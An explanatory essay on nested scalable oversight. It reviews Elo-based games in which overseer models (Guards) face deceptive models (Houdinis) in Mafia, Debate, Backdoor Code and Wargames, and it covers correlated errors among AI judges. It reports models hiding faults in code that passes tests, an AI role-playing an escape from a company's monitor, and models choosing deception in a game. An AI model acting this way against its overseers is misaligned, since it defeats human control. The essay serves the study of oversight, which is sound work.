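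Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's probability of winning is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*H* − *G*)/400</sup>)

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A Guard that is 200 points ahead wins 76 per cent of games, and one that is 400 points ahead wins 91 per cent. A Guard wins 24 per cent of games when it is 200 points behind and 9 per cent when it is 400 points behind.

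To see how skill at these games depends on a model's general ability, the researchers measured that ability by the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

The expected curve of a model's game rating against its general ability has two plateaus. Below some level of general ability, the model can't play the game at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above a higher level, it already plays as well as anyone can. In between, its rating rises in a straight line, and the slope is the number of points it gains in the game for each point of general ability.

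A simple counting game illustrates the upper plateau. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Once a model has found this strategy, greater intelligence can't help it play better. Engels and colleagues had models write programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings roughly followed the expected curve.

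### Four games

The four games that followed were closer to real oversight.

| Game | What the Houdini does | What the Guard does | Guard's rating as models improved | Houdini's rating as models improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers and eliminates them one by one | Plays a villager and votes on whom to expel | Rose | Rose more slowly |
| Debate | Argues before a judge | Judges which answer is right | Rose | Stayed level |
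| Backdoor Code | Hides a fault in a working program | Inspects the program | Rose slightly | Rose steeply |
| Wargames | Plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company | Plays the company's monitor | Rose | Stayed roughly level |

In three of the games, general ability helped the overseer more than the system it was overseeing. Backdoor Code was the exception because stronger Houdinis were more likely to produce a fault that worked, meaning that the program still passed its usual tests but gave a wrong output for an input the Houdini had chosen. Their faults weren't harder to detect, so their rating would presumably rise more slowly once nearly all their attempts worked.

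Even the strongest Houdinis won little more than 50 per cent of the time against the weakest Guards in this game. But a Guard that flagged every program would have won every time, so the win rates don't reflect false alarms.

The pattern of debate results in the table held for three of the four question sets, but neither side improved much on the other. Each set contained only 20 questions.

### Multiplying the links

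A chain succeeds only if every link succeeds, so Engels and colleagues multiply the links' probabilities of success. Suppose people trust one model and want to oversee another that is 400 points stronger in general ability. They could use one link of 400 points, two of 200, or four of 100. For simplicity, assume both slopes are 1, so each extra point of general ability gives either side one extra point in the game.

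If a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability are evenly matched, an overseer that is 200 points behind wins 24.0 per cent of the time, and two such links both hold 5.8 per cent of the time. If the game instead gives the Guard a 400-point head start, the same overseer is effectively 200 points ahead. It then wins 76.0 per cent of the time, and both links hold 57.7 per cent of the time.

| Number of links | Chain succeeds, no head start | Chain succeeds, 400-point head start |
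|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 30.6% |

In general, if *D* is the total gap in general ability, *A* the Guard's head start and *n* the number of links, the chain's probability of success is

[1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*D*/*n* − *A*)/400</sup>)]<sup>*n*</sup>

Adding links makes each one easier, because *D*/*n* shrinks, but it also adds another chance to fail. Without a head start, even a very narrow link holds only about half the time, so extra links always make the chain less reliable. With a head start of 400 points, a very narrow link holds about 91 per cent of the time. Dividing the gap once then helps, but dividing it further adds more risk than it removes.

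A chain can succeed much more often than a single link when the gap is wide and the game strongly favours the Guard. With a gap of 1,000 points and a head start of 800, a single link succeeds 24 per cent of the time and a six-link chain succeeds 86 per cent of the time.

### How wide a link should be

The 2012 reply to Armstrong left open how wide a link could be. Engels and colleagues' model gives an answer for games that overwhelmingly favour the Guard. When both slopes are 1, the best number of links approaches

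*D* × ln(10) / 400

This makes each link about 174 points wide. For a gap of 1,500 points, the formula gives 8.6 links, and nine were best in a numerical search.

They also proved that a single link is best when players of equal ability are equally likely to win, or when the game overwhelmingly favours the Houdini. Their numerical results suggest the same for games that favour the Houdini only moderately. A chain can therefore help an overseer supervise across a wider gap in ability, but only in games that already favour the overseer.

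The best number of links also depends on the slopes. If Guards improve faster than Houdinis, the Guard's advantage grows further up the chain, so the best number of links rises as the gap widens. In Backdoor Code, where Houdinis improved faster, two links were best over a limited range of gaps, and the best number fell back to one for wider gaps.

A single link is also best when Guard performance has plateaued. If the trusted Guard already plays as well as any Guard can, replacing it with a more intelligent one doesn't improve the oversight.

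### The rates at a gap of 400 points

Using the slopes they had measured and the best number of links, Engels and colleagues estimated how often a chain would succeed across a gap of 400 points:

- 51.7 per cent in Debate
- 13.5 per cent in Mafia
- 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code
- 9.4 per cent in Wargames.

The rates fall further when the system at the top is stronger. Debate's figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

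A gap of 400 points is wider than the whole range of models in the study, which spanned 274 points on Chatbot Arena, from a small Llama model rated 1,103 to a version of GPT-4o rated 1,377. The estimates therefore extend the fitted lines beyond the data and assume that neither side reaches a plateau. The researchers also ran only single games and calculated the results for chains of two or more links.

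For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite American safety standards that require aircraft to have a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour, and nuclear reactors to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. These standards are per hour or per year, whereas the oversight figures are per attempt. To connect the two, the researchers suppose that a developer repeats the process at regular intervals and that a single failure means permanent loss of control. If each attempt fails with probability *p*, the chance of still being in control after *k* attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

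With one attempt a year and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, this chance would fall to 50 per cent after about 6,900 years. It would take 69 years with a failure rate of 1 per cent, and just over one year with the rate estimated for Debate.

Under the model, the Guard would need a head start of about 1,920 points for a two-link chain across 400 points to fail only once in 10,000 attempts. With that head start, it would lose about one game in 63,000 to a Houdini of equal general ability. None of the four games gives the Guard a head start close to that size.

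### Models told to play the villain

Engels and colleagues instructed their Houdinis to be deceptive. They note that training models to behave deceptively would be more realistic, but they couldn't do this with the many commercial models in the study. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames so often that they left the model out.

Wargames is the least like real conduct, because the Houdini only had to describe an escape. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated the game and decided whether the escape had succeeded. In 12 per cent of the games, the narrator had the AI trying to manipulate a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma, who seems to be a character from a chatbot website. The Houdinis' ratings may have stayed level partly because the narrator couldn't tell a brilliant plan from an ordinary one. If so, the game would underestimate strong systems.

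Backdoor Code involved real programs, but the faults only had to pass automated tests and were often obvious to people. Real attackers can spread a fault over several files.

How well a model deceives when told to is also different from how often it chooses to deceive. In the game in *Four Bridges* (2026), only one agent knows that a certain room is deadly. GPT-5.6 Terra behaved deceptively in 6 per cent of its games as the informed agent, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in all of theirs. The two Claude models usually proposed the deadly room to another agent. Grok mostly kept quiet or went along with a plan that put somebody in it.

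A developer therefore needs to know how often a system would try to evade oversight, as well as the failure rate in an oversight game. Suppose a Guard stops 10 per cent of attempts to evade it. If the system makes an attempt in every case, 90 per cent of cases end badly, compared with about 5 per cent if it makes an attempt in 6 per cent of cases. But *Four Bridges* is itself a game, and a model's behaviour there may not predict what it would do when the stakes are real.

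### Chat rankings as a measure of intelligence

Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect what people like in a reply. Engels and colleagues consider them a reasonable but imperfect measure, and suggest the imperfection may explain why some weak models didn't fit the expected curve in the counting game.

The more important assumption is that general ability, however measured, makes a model a better overseer. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, tested ten models in a four-player version of Mafia and found no consistent advantage for larger ones. The mafioso first eliminates a villager, and a detective learns who the mafioso is. The detective and the mafioso then each try to convince the remaining villager, who has no information of its own. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, was right 85.7 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a much more prominent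 model, was right 50.6 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, and ranked below two models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Over 14,000 games, Costa and Vicente could predict the results fairly well from three numbers: the mafioso's skill at deceiving (*m*), the detective's skill at disclosing the truth (*d*), and the villager's sensitivity to the difference (*v*). If *p* is the mafioso's chance of winning, then

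ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *v*(*m* − *d*)

In the Elo formula, a better Guard always improves the odds of successful oversight, but here a more sensitive villager helps only if the detective is more convincing than the mafioso. If the mafioso is more convincing by 0.5 (*m* − *d* = 0.5), raising the villager's sensitivity *v* from 1 to 2 increases the mafioso's chance of winning from 62 to 73 per cent. Similarly, an overseer that depends on another system's report could become easier to fool as it becomes more responsive to arguments.

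This study shows that a model's general ranking is a poor predictor of how well it will do as an overseer in a particular task. It does not directly contradict the earlier Mafia result, because believing a truthful witness is a different task from finding a liar unaided.

None of these rankings of overseers includes people, although a chain has to start with them. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) notes that Werewolf Arena, an earlier benchmark based on Mafia, rates language models only against one another. None of the Guards in Engels and colleagues' games was a person, so we can't get a success rate from the results for people overseeing the weakest AI.

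The study's strongest model dates from early 2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the four games with 2026 models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites the study for its question of how oversight scales, but proposes its own method.

### Overseers that make the same mistakes

In Engels and colleagues' model, a link's success depends only on the two ratings, not on whether the overseer and the system it oversees think alike. This matters because an overseer can't correct a mistake that it would have made itself.

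Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with models of about the same accuracy from other developers, and found that stronger models make more similar mistakes. Their measure adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

They also found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after allowing for accuracy. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have definite answers, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen model 41. The study shows a correlation but doesn't establish that similarity causes the favouritism.

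*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. A judge that relied on its own answers overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted the mistakes they shared. It underrated stronger models, because it marked their answers wrong whenever they were right and it was wrong. In a chain, the overseer is always the weaker model, so it would accept the mistakes it shares with the stronger one and reject correct answers that it could not have reached itself.

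More recent models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two replies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, were each right more than 90 per cent of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

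By contrast, the errors of leading models and small open ones were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.07. This suggests that a wide capability gap might have an advantage that Engels and colleagues' model leaves out. Hossain and colleagues' averages allow a rough estimate of its size. If two judges have error rates *a* and *b*, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the share of cases in which both are wrong is

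*ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

The six leading models in the study were wrong 11 per cent of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.44. Two of them would therefore both be wrong in about 5.5 per cent of cases, compared with 1.2 per cent if their errors were independent. Suppose one of them makes a judgement and an overseer flags it whenever the overseer disagrees.

| Overseer | Average accuracy | Mistakes it would miss | Correct judgements it would flag |
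|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 89% | About 50% | About 6% |
| A small open model | 66% | About 43% | About 33% |

The small model would catch slightly more mistakes than the strong one, but it would also raise about five times as many false alarms. Links that span a smaller capability gap reduce the false alarms, but they probably also make the overseer more like the system it oversees.

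This similarity can greatly reduce the chance that every link in a chain catches the mistake in front of it. If the leading models' errors were independent, an overseer would catch 89 per cent of the other model's mistakes, and two links would both succeed 79 per cent of the time. With the measured correlation, each link catches about 50 per cent, and both succeed only 25 per cent of the time.

These judges were comparing replies, not overseeing one another, and none was trying to deceive. A fault that a Houdini plants is deliberate rather than a mistake. Resembling the Guard could still help the Houdini, because it can predict what the Guard will notice by considering what it would notice itself.

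### A fault shared by every link

Failures can also coincide across links. Engels and colleagues treat the links as independent, but acknowledge that errors in one step may compound or reduce errors in the next.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate how shared failures affect ten safety measures, any one of which is enough to prevent a disaster. If the measures always fail together, the extra ones add nothing. Shared failures have the opposite effect on a chain, which breaks if any link fails. A chain whose links tend to fail together is more likely to hold than one whose links fail independently at the same rates.

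| Arrangement (each part works 90% of the time) | Succeeds if failures are independent | Succeeds if failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Ten safety measures, any one of which is enough | 99.99999999% | 90% |
| Ten links, all of which must hold | 35% | 90% |

If developers know each link's true success rate, assuming independence is therefore pessimistic. But tests may overestimate every link in the same way. Suppose that 10 per cent of the faults in real systems are of a kind that no model in the chain can recognise, perhaps because all the models learned from similar text, and that the tests included none of them. Every estimate must then be multiplied by 0.9, so the two-link chain with a 400-point head start succeeds 51.9 per cent of the time instead of 57.7. More importantly, no chain of these models can succeed more than 90 per cent of the time, however many links it has and however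 well each performs in tests.

Taking a vote among several overseers at each link helps less when they make the same mistakes, which is the problem Dung and Mai describe. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging how two statements are related. The panel provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered 98.4 per cent of the questions correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

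Mixing strong and weak judges helps somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to the six leading ones, the panel's information rose from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. A panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok was more accurate still, at 93.3 per cent.

Shared faults can also come from sources other than training. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns that many copies of a model with the same weights can all fail in the same way. It also describes a circular dependence when AI systems help write the monitors and logging software that will later oversee AI. If one model wrote the monitoring software for a whole chain, a single flaw could disable every link at once.
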